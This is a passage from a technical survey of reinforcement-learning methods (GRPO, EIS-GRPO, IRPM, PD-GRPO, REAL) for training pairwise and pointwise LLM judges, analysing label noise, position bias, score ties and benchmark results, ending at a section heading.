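A wrong label turns every reward of 1 in the group into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. The mean changes from *m* to 1 − *m* and the standard deviation stays the same, so each advantage keeps its size but changes sign. If seven of eight judgments picked the better response, each of those seven gets −0.38 and the mistaken one gets +2.65. If all the judgments in a group agree, the wrong label has no effect because every advantage is still zero.

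If a share *e* of labels are wrong, the expected advantage of a judgment is:

$$(1-e)A + e(-A) = (1-2e)A$$

When 10% of labels are wrong, 80% of the training signal remains. If three annotators vote on a pair that splits opinion 55 to 45, the majority label is wrong 42.5% of the time, and only 15% of the signal remains. The noise in each update doesn't shrink with the signal, so a developer would need about 44 times as many such pairs to learn the right direction with the same confidence as from error-free labels.

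Label errors tend to fall on the pairs that GRPO weights most. For example, if half the pairs in a training set are clear (95% correct verdicts, 2% wrong labels) and half are close (50% correct verdicts, 40% wrong labels), the close pairs supply 80% of the total push and nearly all of the push in the wrong direction. After pushes in opposite directions cancel, the close pairs supply only about 45% of the net push.

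For some types of pair, more than half the labels may be wrong, for example if annotators usually prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The factor 1 − 2*e* is then negative, and training teaches the judge to make the same mistake.

### Why results on noisy rewards may not carry over

Several studies have found that GRPO is robust to errors in its rewards. Most of these studies introduce a separate error for each rollout, whereas a wrong gold label affects the whole group.

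Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, worked out the difference for groups in which every rollout is truly correct. If a grader independently marks each correct rollout as a failure with probability *q*, a group of eight looks mixed with probability:

$$1 - (1-q)^8 - q^8$$

That probability is 15% when *q* is 0.02, 34% when it is 0.05 and 57% when it is 0.10. If the grader wrongly fails one of eight correct rollouts, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.47 (using the sample standard deviation). If the whole group shares one grading error, the probability of a falsely mixed group is zero. Sakib studied an agent that uses software tools and a grader whose only errors are failing correct work, but the arithmetic applies to any group with rewards of 0 and 1.

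Independent errors create false contrasts in groups that should give no training signal. A wrong gold label has no effect on those groups, but it reverses the signal in groups with mixed verdicts. When training a pairwise judge, most errors are wrong labels, because checking whether a verdict is A or B almost never fails.

A grader that errs at random will probably mark the same rollout differently next time, so its mistakes average out. A wrong label, however, stays in the dataset and pushes the judge in the same direction every time the pair comes up.

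*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a reassuring result that needs this caution. A model with about a billion parameters was trained on school mathematics while 10% of the verdicts on its answers were flipped at random. By the formula above, it should have lost 20% of its signal, but it retained 91–106% of what training with clean rewards achieved. According to the paper, this is because flips rescale the expected reward and GRPO's normalisation removes any rescaling.

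Normalisation only removes a rescaling that applies equally to every reward in a group, however, and random flips don't do that. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the expected gap between the advantages of good and bad rollouts under independent errors:

$$\frac{1 - \delta_{FP} - \delta_{FN}}{\sigma}$$

The two δ terms are the rates at which the grader passes bad rollouts and fails good ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The numerator still shrinks as errors increase. The optimiser is a better explanation, which *Prompt Dominance* also mentions. Adam, the usual choice, adjusts its step size so that shrinking every gradient by the same factor makes no difference. This helps when errors are spread evenly over the data, but when they are concentrated in close pairs, the useful signal from those pairs shrinks relative to the rest, and Adam can't restore it.

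*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) analyses independent reward errors and finds that a model trained on noisy rewards still improves on its starting point, but settles at a lower accuracy than one trained on clean rewards, however long training lasts.

A grader's errors can be corrected for during training if their rates are known. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) simulated a grader that passed 10% of wrong answers and failed 20% of right ones. One of its corrections subtracts the first rate from each reward and divides the result by one minus the sum of both rates. On six mathematics benchmarks, training with the corrections came close to training on clean rewards.

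In an ordinary GRPO judge, it matters where in the calculation this correction is applied, because subtracting one constant from every reward in a group and dividing by another doesn't change the group-normalised advantages. The larger problem is that an average error rate doesn't identify which pairs are mislabelled, and those pairs need their advantages reversed.

### Lucky guesses

A pairwise judge has two possible verdicts, so a guess is right half the time, and a correct guess is rewarded along with all the reasoning before it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes the same weakness in training on final answers generally.

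Unlike copying filtered judgments, GRPO penalises wrong guesses. A filter only discards them, so the only guesses the student trains on are those that happened to be right. Suppose that on some pair, 20% of judgments find the real difference and the other 80% guess, so that 60% of verdicts are correct. In a large group, a correct verdict gets a normalised reward of +0.82 and a wrong one gets −1.22. Judgments that find the difference therefore average +0.82, while guesses average −0.20. Two thirds of the positively rewarded judgments are guesses, but over many groups training still favours the judgments that find the difference.

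This depends on some judgments finding the difference. If none do, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce, and every update is noise. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) deliberately created this situation for mathematics and code by deciding each response's reward with a coin flip, so the signs of the advantages depended only on chance. A judge that can't tell two responses apart is in much the same situation, except that its verdicts may follow a superficial feature. If longer responses are slightly more likely to be labelled the winner, judgments that favour length will receive above-average reward.

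Wrong labels also weaken the preference for sound reasoning. When 40% of labels are wrong, the average advantage of the sound judgments in the example falls from +0.82 to +0.16.

Rewarding something besides the verdict makes a lucky guess less likely to get the full reward. VA-Judger gives half the reward for matching the reasons that annotators marked. A cheaper option is to require the same verdict after swapping the order of the responses.

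### J1: rewarding verdicts that survive a swap

Whitehouse and colleagues used GRPO to train judges on 22,000 response pairs, built so that the better response was known. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model altered the instruction and answered the altered version, producing a worse response to the original. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the rejected response had a wrong final answer. This method keeps label errors low, but many of the pairs are probably not near-tied.

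They put both orders of each pair in the same batch and compared two rewards. The first was the usual reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The second gave 1 only when the judge was correct in both orders.

One way to implement the second reward is to pair each judgment with one from the other order. If the judge is correct with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the two orders, the expected reward is $p_1 p_2$. Guessing then earns a reward a quarter of the time instead of half. Training also focuses more on the weaker order. If $p_1$ is 0.9 and $p_2$ is 0.2, a small gain in $p_2$ raises the expected reward 4.5 times as much as an equal gain in $p_1$.

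The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter judge on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 response pairs with checkable answers. The pairs are not limited to near-tied ones. The last column is the remainder after the other two.

| Training | Correct in both orders | Verdict changes with order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
| One random order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
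| Both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |

The consistency reward made the judge more consistent but no better at identifying the better response. The share of pairs on which its verdict changed with response order fell by about 8 percentage points. Verdicts became correct in both orders on nearly 5 of those points and wrong in both on just over 3, which is about the split its existing accuracy would predict. Its accuracy fell slightly in each order, from 59.2% to 58.4% in one and from 58.4% to 58.2% in the other.

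On JudgeBench, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 42.0% to 45.4%. The judge trained with the ordinary reward was 12 points more accurate in one order than in the other. The judge trained with the consistency reward also had a 12-point gap, but in favour of the opposite order.

Another J1 experiment suggests how much of this could be chance. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried penalising wrong verdicts instead of giving them zero. If the penalty is −1 and every judgment has a readable verdict, this doubles both the gap between the rewards and their standard deviation, so the advantages don't change. The two judges should therefore differ only by chance in training. Their scores were within half a point on three benchmarks, but differed by 2.6 points on RM-Bench, 2.9 on JudgeBench and 6.3 on FollowBenchEval, which has only 205 pairs. The consistency reward's gain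 of 3.4 points on JudgeBench is only slightly larger than the 2.9-point difference there. The drop in how often verdicts change on PPE Correctness is harder to attribute to chance, because the judges trained with and without the penalty differed by just 0.1 points in accuracy on that benchmark.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) rewarded a different kind of consistency in *FairJudge*. Their judge can compare two responses or score each one alone, and the final GRPO stage gave higher rewards when the two methods agreed. Adding this stage raised the judge's agreement with human labels on a test set from 74.5% to 76.8%.

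Unlike J1's, their judge can also call a tie. On their own benchmark, the GRPO stage raised agreement from 68.9% to 71.5%, while macro-F1, which here gives equal weight to the verdicts A, B and tie, rose from 59.7 to 67.6. The much larger gain in macro-F1 suggests the judge improved most on its least common verdict, probably the tie. That would matter for near-tied pairs, but this benchmark comes from the same source as the training data.

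### J4R: pooling both orders of a pair

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) began *J4R* by observing that judges are less consistent on harder tasks. They compared 11 judges on three benchmarks of ordinary chat and summarisation and on JudgeBench, which tests reasoning, and found that position consistency was lowest on JudgeBench. They measured task difficulty rather than how close the two responses in a pair were, though JudgeBench takes both responses from the same strong model.

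They conclude that the judges were guessing, but inconsistency can also come from a fixed preference for the first or second response. GRPO makes large updates when a judge guesses, because the verdicts in a group differ, and no updates when a judge has a fixed preference, because the verdicts all agree.

Their algorithm, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), samples half of each group with the responses in one order and half in the other. It then adds two advantages. One compares a judgment with all the judgments in both orders, and the other compares it only with those in its own order:

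$$A_{i,\ell} = \frac{r_{i,\ell} - \bar{r}_{\text{both}}}{s_{\text{both}}} + \frac{r_{i,\ell} - \bar{r}_{\ell}}{s_{\ell}}$$

ℓ is the order in which the two responses were presented for judgment *i*. The gold label must switch between A and B when the order is swapped, and the update must use the token probabilities computed with the responses in order ℓ. Otherwise training would reward the letter A in a context where B is correct.

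Suppose the judge is correct in 12 of 16 judgments in the first order and 4 of 16 in the second:

| Judgment | Own order only | Both orders pooled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order, correct | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.58 |
| First order, wrong | −1.73 | −1.00 | −2.73 |
| Second order, correct | +1.73 | +1.00 | +2.73 |
| Second order, wrong | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

If the judge always picks the first response, all 16 judgments in one order are correct and all 16 in the other are wrong. Advantages normalised within each order are then zero, but those normalised across both orders are +1 and −1, so training can still make the wrong verdicts less likely. This effect is weak if the judge is nearly certain, because lowering a verdict's probability by a given amount takes a much larger change in the model at 99% than at 50%. Ordinary GRPO can also learn from such pairs if the judge occasionally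 gives a correct verdict in the order it usually gets wrong. If it is right 5% of the time in that order, 56% of groups of 16 will contain both correct and wrong verdicts, and a lone correct verdict gets an advantage of +3.87.

The pooled term changes how noisy the updates are and how much weight each pair gets, but it doesn't reward agreement between the two orders as such. Xu and colleagues say it teaches the judge to treat both orders as equivalent, but the pooled mean is a baseline, and subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the judgment being scored leaves the expected update unchanged (Sakib proves this for a mean taken over the other rollouts, without division by the standard deviation). The judge becomes more consistent mainly by being right more often in both orders.

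They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and reading-comprehension questions. They tested it on JudgeBench and on their own ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs. In measuring accuracy, they counted a pair as correct only if the judge was right with the two answers in both orders.

| Training | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench consistency |
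|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples | 51.1% | 76.0% | 38.8% | 71.6% |
| Pooled advantage only | 49.1% | 69.4% | 38.0% | 68.6% |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

The third row is the fairest comparison with EIS-GRPO, because both methods sampled 16 judgments in each order and made the same number of updates. EIS-GRPO got 20 more of the 350 JudgeBench pairs right, and about 92 more on ReasoningJudgeBench. Doubling the rollouts for the separate-example version raised its scores to only 51.7% on JudgeBench and 42.0% on ReasoningJudgeBench. Part of EIS-GRPO's advantage came from verdicts that changed less often with the order of the responses. A verdict that changes with the order is right in exactly one of the two orders, so the table also gives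 the average accuracy in a single order. By that measure, EIS-GRPO led the third row by about 3 points on JudgeBench and 2 points on ReasoningJudgeBench.

Using the pooled advantage alone barely changed the judge's performance. Xu and colleagues explain this with an example in which the judge does well in one order and badly in the other. A judgment that is unusually good for the weak order is about average in the pooled group, so training reinforces it only weakly. Its advantage is 1.732 within its own order and 0.285 in the pooled group. (The appendix prints 1.732 for both, but its total of 2.017 requires a pooled value of 0.285.) The example better explains why the judge would learn slowly than why it would learn almost nothing.

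The method also needs large groups. On ReasoningJudgeBench, accuracy was 40.9% with 16 judgments per pair, 40.7% with 24, 45.0% with 32 and 44.7% with 64. With 16, EIS-GRPO did no better than ordinary GRPO with 32 judgments in one order. Accuracy changed little except between 24 and 32, which could also mean that results vary a good deal between training runs, as J1's did.

J1 and J4R both trained on pairs in which one response was known to be worse, so their results show how to reduce position bias when labels are reliable. Neither tested its method on pairs whose labels came from divided human votes.

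### Dropping unanimous groups and changing the scale

Two general variants of GRPO change how much each pair counts. One of them, DAPO, drops unanimous groups, among other changes, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Unanimous groups have zero advantages, so dropping them mainly keeps the number of useful groups steady as the judge improves.

DAPO's sampling can both help and hurt a judge trained on some bad labels. Late in training, the mixed groups come mostly from close pairs and from clear pairs that the judge still gets wrong. Ordinary GRPO then has fewer useful groups per batch, while DAPO refills the batch with more of them, including those with wrong or arbitrary labels. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that neither this kind of sampling nor modified clipping beat plain GRPO on a dataset with real annotation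 errors. The study did not train judges, but the errors in its dataset resemble wrong gold labels more closely than random flips do.

Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation. With eight judgments, the advantages are ±0.5 when four are correct, and +0.125 and −0.875 when seven are. Removing the division increases the relative influence of undecided pairs, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages most in lopsided groups. Under GRPO, the average magnitude of the advantage is about four times as large on a pair the judge gets right 50% of the time as on one it gets right 95% of the time. Under Dr. GRPO, it is more than five times as large.

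Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by the number of tokens in each judgment. Under that division, each token of a wrong judgment gets half the penalty if the judgment is twice as long. This encourages long judgments when the judge is likely to be wrong, as it often is on close pairs. Hong and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train the baseline judges for their self-distillation method, but did not compare it with ordinary GRPO. Its effect on judges, like DAPO's, still needs a direct test.

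Removing the division also lets soft labels work for close pairs. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A, and a developer rewards a verdict of A with 0.55 and a verdict of B with 0.45. If a group contains four verdicts for each response, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so GRPO assigns advantages of +1 and −1, as if every annotator had preferred A. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.05, compared with ±0.5 for a unanimous vote, so the divided pair counts a tenth as much.

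Even then, the judge's expected reward is highest when it picks A every time, so it doesn't learn to be 55% confident. A reward model trained on soft labels, by contrast, stops widening the margin once it matches the vote. A developer who wants to keep ordinary GRPO could get the same weighting by multiplying each group's advantages by the gap between the two vote shares, 0.10 in this case, but would need enough votes per pair to estimate that gap.

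## Training a judge that scores one response at a time

A pairwise judge only picks the better of two responses, but training a policy requires a reward for every response in a batch. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgments, while a pointwise judge needs eight. A pointwise judge also can't favour whichever response comes first. However, it often gives the same score to two responses of similar quality.

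### Why separate scores tie

The judges in *IRPM* can give any score from 0.0 to 10.0. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, still gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of pairs, averaged over the paper's benchmarks. The judge's instructions describe a score of 6 to 8 as mostly helpful with minor issues. Two responses with different minor issues can both get a 7 because the judge scores each one separately, without comparing how serious their issues are.

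Ties are much more common without training. In *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored images from 0 to 10 and gave both images the same score in 40.9% of pairs from GenAI-Bench and 56.6% of image-generation pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2. The scale allowed decimals, so the model probably used only a few of the available values.

How ties are counted can change a judge's reported accuracy by several points. IRPM counts a tie as half correct, which is what a coin toss would earn on average. For image generation, Bai and colleagues leave ties out of their main results. Their finished judge scores 67.9% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 with ties left out and 63.9% with half credit for ties. Leaving ties out removes the pairs the judge could not separate, so a judge that ties more often can look more accurate.

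### Turning one label into rewards for separate scores

Most preference datasets record which response is better but give neither response a score of its own. IRPM turns this single label into rewards for a pointwise judge:

1. **Sample.** The judge scores the chosen response four times and the rejected response four times, writing a critique before each score.
2. **Compare.** A score for the chosen response earns +1 if it is above the average score of the rejected response, and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected response earns +1 if it is below the average score of the chosen response, and −1 otherwise.
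3. **Normalise.** The algorithm calculates group-normalised advantages separately for each response's four scores, then updates the judge as in ordinary GRPO.

A developer can also require a margin δ between a score and the opposing average:

$$r_i^{\text{chosen}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s_i^{\text{chosen}} > \bar{s}^{\text{rejected}} + \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 8, 7, 7 and 6 (average 7) and the rejected response scores 7, 7, 6 and 5 (average 6.25). The table below shows the rewards and advantages when δ is zero. Its last column shows the advantages under an alternative reward that grows with the gap between the scores.

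| Response | Score | IRPM reward | IRPM advantage | Advantage if the reward grows with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 8 | +1 | +0.58 | +1.34 |
| Chosen | 7 (twice) | +1 | +0.58 | +0.07 |
| Chosen | 6 | −1 | −1.73 | −1.48 |
| Rejected | 7 (twice) | −1 | −1.00 | −0.94 |
| Rejected | 6 | +1 | +1.00 | +0.44 |
| Rejected | 5 | +1 | +1.00 | +1.43 |

IRPM gives the same reward to the score of 8 and the two scores of 7, because all three are above the rejected response's average. Once every score is on the correct side of the other response's average, all the rewards are +1 and the advantages are zero. Training then stops pushing the scores apart, so a close pair can stay at 7.5 and 7.0.

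If all eight scores are 7, every reward is −1 and the advantages are again zero. The judge can learn from a tie only if its scores vary when it judges the same response again. This may be why lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 74.0% to 72.1%.

IRPM's best results came from training without near-tied pairs. Annotators had rated how strong each preference was, and dropping the pairs they rated only slightly different raised the same average from 70.7% to 72.9%. Setting δ to one point for the strongest preferences and zero for the rest raised it to 74.0%. The gain from dropping close pairs fits the earlier point that their labels are noisy, but neither benchmark result is broken down by how close the pairs were.

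*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same comparison with the opposing average. It multiplies the reward for a successful score by a function of the gap, and this function can be constant or grow with the gap. The judge also writes criteria to suit each prompt, and it has supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

They compared it with a scalar reward model trained on the same data using the Bradley–Terry loss. Both started from Qwen3-8B. In RM-Bench's hard level, the better response is written plainly and the worse one more elaborately. The easy level swaps the two styles.

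| Model | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench medium | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 79.5% | 70.8% | 62.8% |
| Scalar reward model | 84.6% | 70.1% | 56.2% |
| PaTaRM | 82.8% | 78.7% | 74.7% |

The scalar model improved when style matched the right response and got worse when style matched the wrong one, so the model had probably learned to reward style. PaTaRM improved at every level. But the levels vary style, not the gap in quality, so they don't show how accuracy changes as pairs get closer in quality. PaTaRM also differs from the scalar model in its written reasoning, criteria and extra training stage, so the reward alone may not explain the gain.

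### Why the reward should stop growing

One version of IRPM rewarded each score by its average Bradley–Terry probability of beating the opposing scores, as in the last column of the worked example. There, the 7s for the chosen response were barely reinforced, while the 8 was strongly reinforced. During training, the scores became increasingly spread out until the judge collapsed. The four other versions, which reward a score for ranking the two responses correctly but give no extra reward for a wider gap, all improved on the untrained model.

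Ordinary Bradley–Terry training also rewards wider gaps between the chosen and rejected scores, but its gradient shrinks as the gap grows. Group normalisation removes this safeguard. Suppose a judge always gives the rejected response a 2, and gives the chosen one an 8 half the time and a 9 the other half. The 8 gets a reward of 0.9975 and the 9 gets 0.9991. After normalisation, their advantages are −1 and +1, so training strongly favours the 9 even though both scores already rank the pair correctly.

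Bai and colleagues found the same problem in their judge, which scores generated and edited images. They call it score polarisation because the scores drift towards opposite ends of the scale. This would be especially harmful on near-tied pairs. If two good images score 10 and 0, a policy trained on those scores will treat a trivial difference as the difference between success and failure.

Their alternative is Pairwise Dual-Group Relative Policy Optimization (PD-GRPO). The judge scores each image eight times, and each score earns a reward of 1 if it is on the correct side of the other image's average score by more than a set margin, and 0 otherwise. PD-GRPO differs from IRPM mainly in normalising the rewards for both images together. In the worked example, five of the eight scores earn a 1, so each of those gets an advantage of +0.77 and each of the other three gets −1.29, whichever response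 it belongs to.

Pooling matters when one side succeeds every time. If the chosen response gets four 8s and the rejected one gets 9, 8, 7 and 6, all the chosen scores succeed and half the rejected ones do. IRPM gives each chosen score an advantage of 0, while PD-GRPO gives each +0.58. Neither paper tests which is better.

Bai and colleagues set the margin to zero for image editing and to 0.05 for image generation, where more of the pairs were tied or nearly tied. If their 0-to-10 scores are rescaled to 0-to-1, that margin is half a point on the original scale. They wanted to separate scores more clearly, but this margin is risky for close pairs. If two images truly differ by 0.2 points, the judge gets no reward unless it exaggerates the difference. IRPM's rule of requiring a larger margin only when people had a strong preference makes more sense.

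They compared PD-GRPO with the growing reward only by plotting the two sets of scores. The plot supports their claim about polarisation but doesn't show which method ranks images more accurately. Their ablations compare the finished judge with other reward models, so they don't isolate the margin or the pooling either. The best evidence on accuracy is the change at each stage of training, here with ties counted as half correct:

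| Judge | GenAI-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2, image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 54.6% | 53.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 67.7% | 62.8% |
| After PD-GRPO | 68.4% | 63.9% |

PD-GRPO added about one point, while supervised fine-tuning added 13 and 9 points. The finished judge tied on 12.2% and 20.7% of pairs, far fewer than the untrained model. Comparing the accuracy figures with and without ties suggests that the fine-tuned judge already tied on only about 12% and 19%, so PD-GRPO probably didn't reduce the ties.

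On the benchmark's image-editing pairs, PD-GRPO raised accuracy from 53.0% to 58.2%. The untrained model scored 30.9% there, well below chance, which suggests that ties counted as errors. Some of the five-point gain may therefore have come from breaking ties.

### When gold scores exist

Some datasets give each response a gold score. The simplest reward gives the judge 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise, but this treats a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the gold score is 5. A squared-error reward is the negative of the squared distance from the gold score, so the 4 gets −1 and the 1 gets −16.

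Group normalisation can shrink the small differences that matter for close pairs. If a judge gives scores of 5, 5, 4 and 1 when the gold score is 5, the advantages are +0.63, +0.63, +0.48 and −1.73. The very bad score of 1 gives the 4 an advantage almost as high as that of the correct scores.

*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both rewards on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the gold scores, averaged over four benchmarks, was 0.632 before reinforcement learning, 0.641 with the exact-match reward and 0.634 with the squared-error reward. Most of the judge's sampled scores were already correct, so they earned identical rewards.

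REAL replaces the score that the judge writes with its expected score, the average of all possible scores weighted by their probabilities:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k \, P(k \mid \text{prompt, response, reasoning})$$

Suppose the gold score is 5. After one line of reasoning, the judge gives a 90% probability to 5 and 10% to 4, so its expected score is 4.9. After a second, the probabilities are 60% and 40%, so its expected score is 4.6. The judge would most likely write 5 in both cases, but the squared errors of the expected scores are 0.01 and 0.16. REAL can therefore favour the first line of reasoning.

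The full loss also rewards the judge for giving the gold score $s^*$ a high probability:

$$L = (\hat{s} - s^*)^2 - \lambda \log P(s^* \mid \text{prompt, response, reasoning})$$

Training has two parts. Reinforcement learning makes reasoning more likely when it leads to a lower loss than the other samples, and ordinary gradient descent adjusts the score probabilities directly. The direct adjustment is needed because the reward depends on the judge's own probabilities, which change as it trains. In practice, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The Mistral judge's correlation reached 0.673 with it alone and 0.679 with both.

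REAL also raised the correlation from 0.619 to 0.670 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.626 to 0.710 for Qwen3-32B. For Mistral, the whole gain came from the three benchmarks that differed from the training data. On the fourth, which came from the same source as the training data, the correlation fell from 0.939 to 0.932.

In one test of REAL with eight samples per prompt, Zhang and colleagues' Mistral judge reached 0.672 when they trained it only on prompts with a mixture of correct and incorrect scores. Adding the prompts on which every score was correct lowered this to 0.656. This result complicates their argument that REAL helps because it can learn even when every sampled score is correct. The expected score may be most useful for ranking the reasoning within groups that contain both correct and incorrect scores.

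None of these results measures accuracy on near-tied pairs. A judge can reach a high correlation by separating good responses from bad ones, even if it orders close responses at random. The Mistral judge's typical error after training was still 0.97 points, much larger than the difference in most close pairs. Errors that affect both responses equally would cancel out, but the correlations don't show how often that happens.

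### Whether finer scores carry information

A developer can also use the expected score to break ties without retraining the judge. If a judge gives one response a 70% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, its expected score is 7.3. If it gives another an 80% chance of a 7 and a 20% chance of a 6, its expected score is 6.8. The judge would usually write 7 for both. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities and is simplest when every score is a single token, which is not the case with IRPM's decimal scale.

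Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of score for Prometheus 2, an older judge with 7 billion parameters. Spearman's correlation compares the rank order of the scores, and Kendall's compares the order within each pair.

| Score used | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written score | 0.591 | 0.576 | 0.493 |
| Expected score | 0.607 | 0.598 | 0.478 |

The drop in Kendall's correlation may look like evidence that the extra decimals are noise, but it can happen even when they are informative. Take 100 pairs, of which 70 have different gold scores and 60 have different written scores. Both differ on 50 pairs, and the judge gets 40 of those in the right order. The usual version of Kendall's correlation is:

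$$\frac{40 - 10}{\sqrt{70 \times 60}} = 0.46$$

Now suppose the expected score breaks the judge's 40 ties. Half of those pairs have different gold scores, and it orders 13 of these 20 correctly. The correlation becomes:

$$\frac{53 - 17}{\sqrt{70 \times 100}} = 0.43$$

It falls because the expected score also separated 20 pairs with equal gold scores, even though it correctly ordered 65% of the pairs with real differences. The finer score discriminates somewhat better but has lost specificity, the ability to recognise equally good responses.

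Averaging several sampled scores is another way to get a finer score. With IRPM's largest judge, averaging two scores per response cut the tie rate from 8.2% to 2.3%, and averaging eight cut it to 0.47%. Average accuracy rose from 77.2% to 79.6% and then to 81.4%. Ties already earned half credit, so breaking them at random wouldn't raise accuracy on average, and the averages must contain real information about which response is better.

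However, much of the gain didn't come from breaking ties. If 5.1% of pairs are tied, breaking every tie correctly adds only half that, about 2.6 points. The table compares this limit with the actual gain from averaging eight scores.

| Benchmark | Pairs tied with one score | Most that breaking ties could add | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 5.1% | 2.6 points | 5.2 points |
| JudgeBench | 9.0% | 4.5 points | 3.1 points |
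| RewardBench | 5.0% | 2.5 points | 3.9 points |
| PPE Correctness | 10.4% | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |
| PPE Preference | 11.3% | 5.7 points | 1.8 points |

On three benchmarks, averaging must also have corrected pairs that a single score had put in the wrong order. The gain was smallest on PPE Preference, whose labels are human votes from Chatbot Arena. If averaging did not reduce accuracy on the benchmark's untied pairs, it broke ties in line with the vote at most 66% of the time. The finer scores seem to carry less information about human preferences than about answers that can be checked, although noise in the votes would also make the gain look smaller.

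For REAL's Mistral judge, averaging ten expected scores raised the Pearson correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681 and left the Spearman correlation unchanged. The expected scores already contained decimals, so averaging had few exact ties to break. Correlation may also be less sensitive than pairwise accuracy to small changes in order.

For a judge that reasons before scoring, sampling several critiques can give a different result from computing an expected score after one critique. If a critique ends by calling the response "a solid 7", the judge may give that score a 99% probability, and the remaining 1% provides little information about quality. Another critique of the same response might have led to an 8, and the expected score from a single critique doesn't capture that uncertainty.

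A judge can have a low tie rate without being accurate, because two equally good responses will rarely have exactly the same average score. *IRPM* suggests that the ties left after averaging eight scores are probably the truly ambiguous cases, but other ambiguous cases may no longer appear as ties. If a judge's scores for each response have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two averages of eight has a standard error of 0.25. A gap of 0.2 points could then easily be due to chance, so a developer should record it as a tie before using the scores to train a policy.

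## Accuracy and stability: what direct comparisons found

Scores from separate papers do not rank these training methods reliably, because the papers use different base models and training pairs. Four studies avoid most of this problem by comparing methods on the same base model and labels. One reports separate results for close pairs, while the other three report results for responses in general.

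### Medical judges on close pairs

De Oliveira and colleagues trained three judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first had supervised fine-tuning on about 48,000 judgments by Claude Opus 4.6 that were readable and agreed with the gold label. The second had only GRPO, in which the untrained model wrote five judgments for each of about 27,000 pairs and received the usual reward for correct verdicts. The third had supervised fine-tuning followed by the same GRPO training.

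The table gives accuracy on the trial-summary and formula tasks, with pairs grouped by rank gap. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the untrained model at the 5% level.

| Rank-gap band | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO alone | Supervised, then GRPO | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (439 pairs) | 62% | 65% | 54%* | 69%* | 72% |
| Medium (440 pairs) | 72% | 79%* | 63%* | 83%* | 87% |
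| Easy (147 pairs) | 79% | 86% | 72% | 90%* | 95% |

Supervised fine-tuning added 3 points on hard pairs and 7 on the others. The gain on hard pairs may be smaller because the teacher judges close pairs less reliably, though a difference this small could be chance. GRPO then added 4 points in every band, so it didn't help more on close pairs, even though it makes its largest updates where verdicts are split.

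The paper tests each judge only against the untrained model, so it doesn't establish whether those 4 points are more than chance. In the hard band, the gain is about 18 of 439 pairs, which would be significant only if there were fewer than about 80 pairs where only one judge was right. Over all three bands, the gain is about 41 of 1,026 pairs, which would be significant even if the two judges' errors were unrelated.

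On hard pairs, the best trained judge matched o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and came within three percentage points of its teacher, which scored only 72%. The gold labels are exact, so mislabeled pairs don't explain the teacher's errors. If the teacher guesses whenever it can't detect a difference, and half of those guesses are right, it missed the difference in 56% of hard pairs.

The other three tasks are exam-style questions with one right and one wrong response:

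| Task | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO alone | Supervised, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial summaries (187 pairs) | 84% | 88% | 78% | 94%* |
| Clinical formulas (839) | 65% | 71%* | 57%* | 75%* |
| MedBullets (308) | 69% | 72% | 63%* | 73% |
| MedQA (1,273) | 79% | 82%* | 71%* | 78% |
| PubMedQA (500) | 79% | 83%* | 74%* | 84%* |
| Average of the five tasks | 75% | 79%* | 69%* | 81%* |

The average gives every task equal weight, which favours the combined method. If every pair counts equally, supervised fine-tuning alone and the combined method both score 78.6%. The GRPO stage raised accuracy on trial summaries and formulas but lowered it by 4 points on MedQA, the largest test. It helped mostly on the two tasks with partly correct answers.

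### Why GRPO alone did so badly

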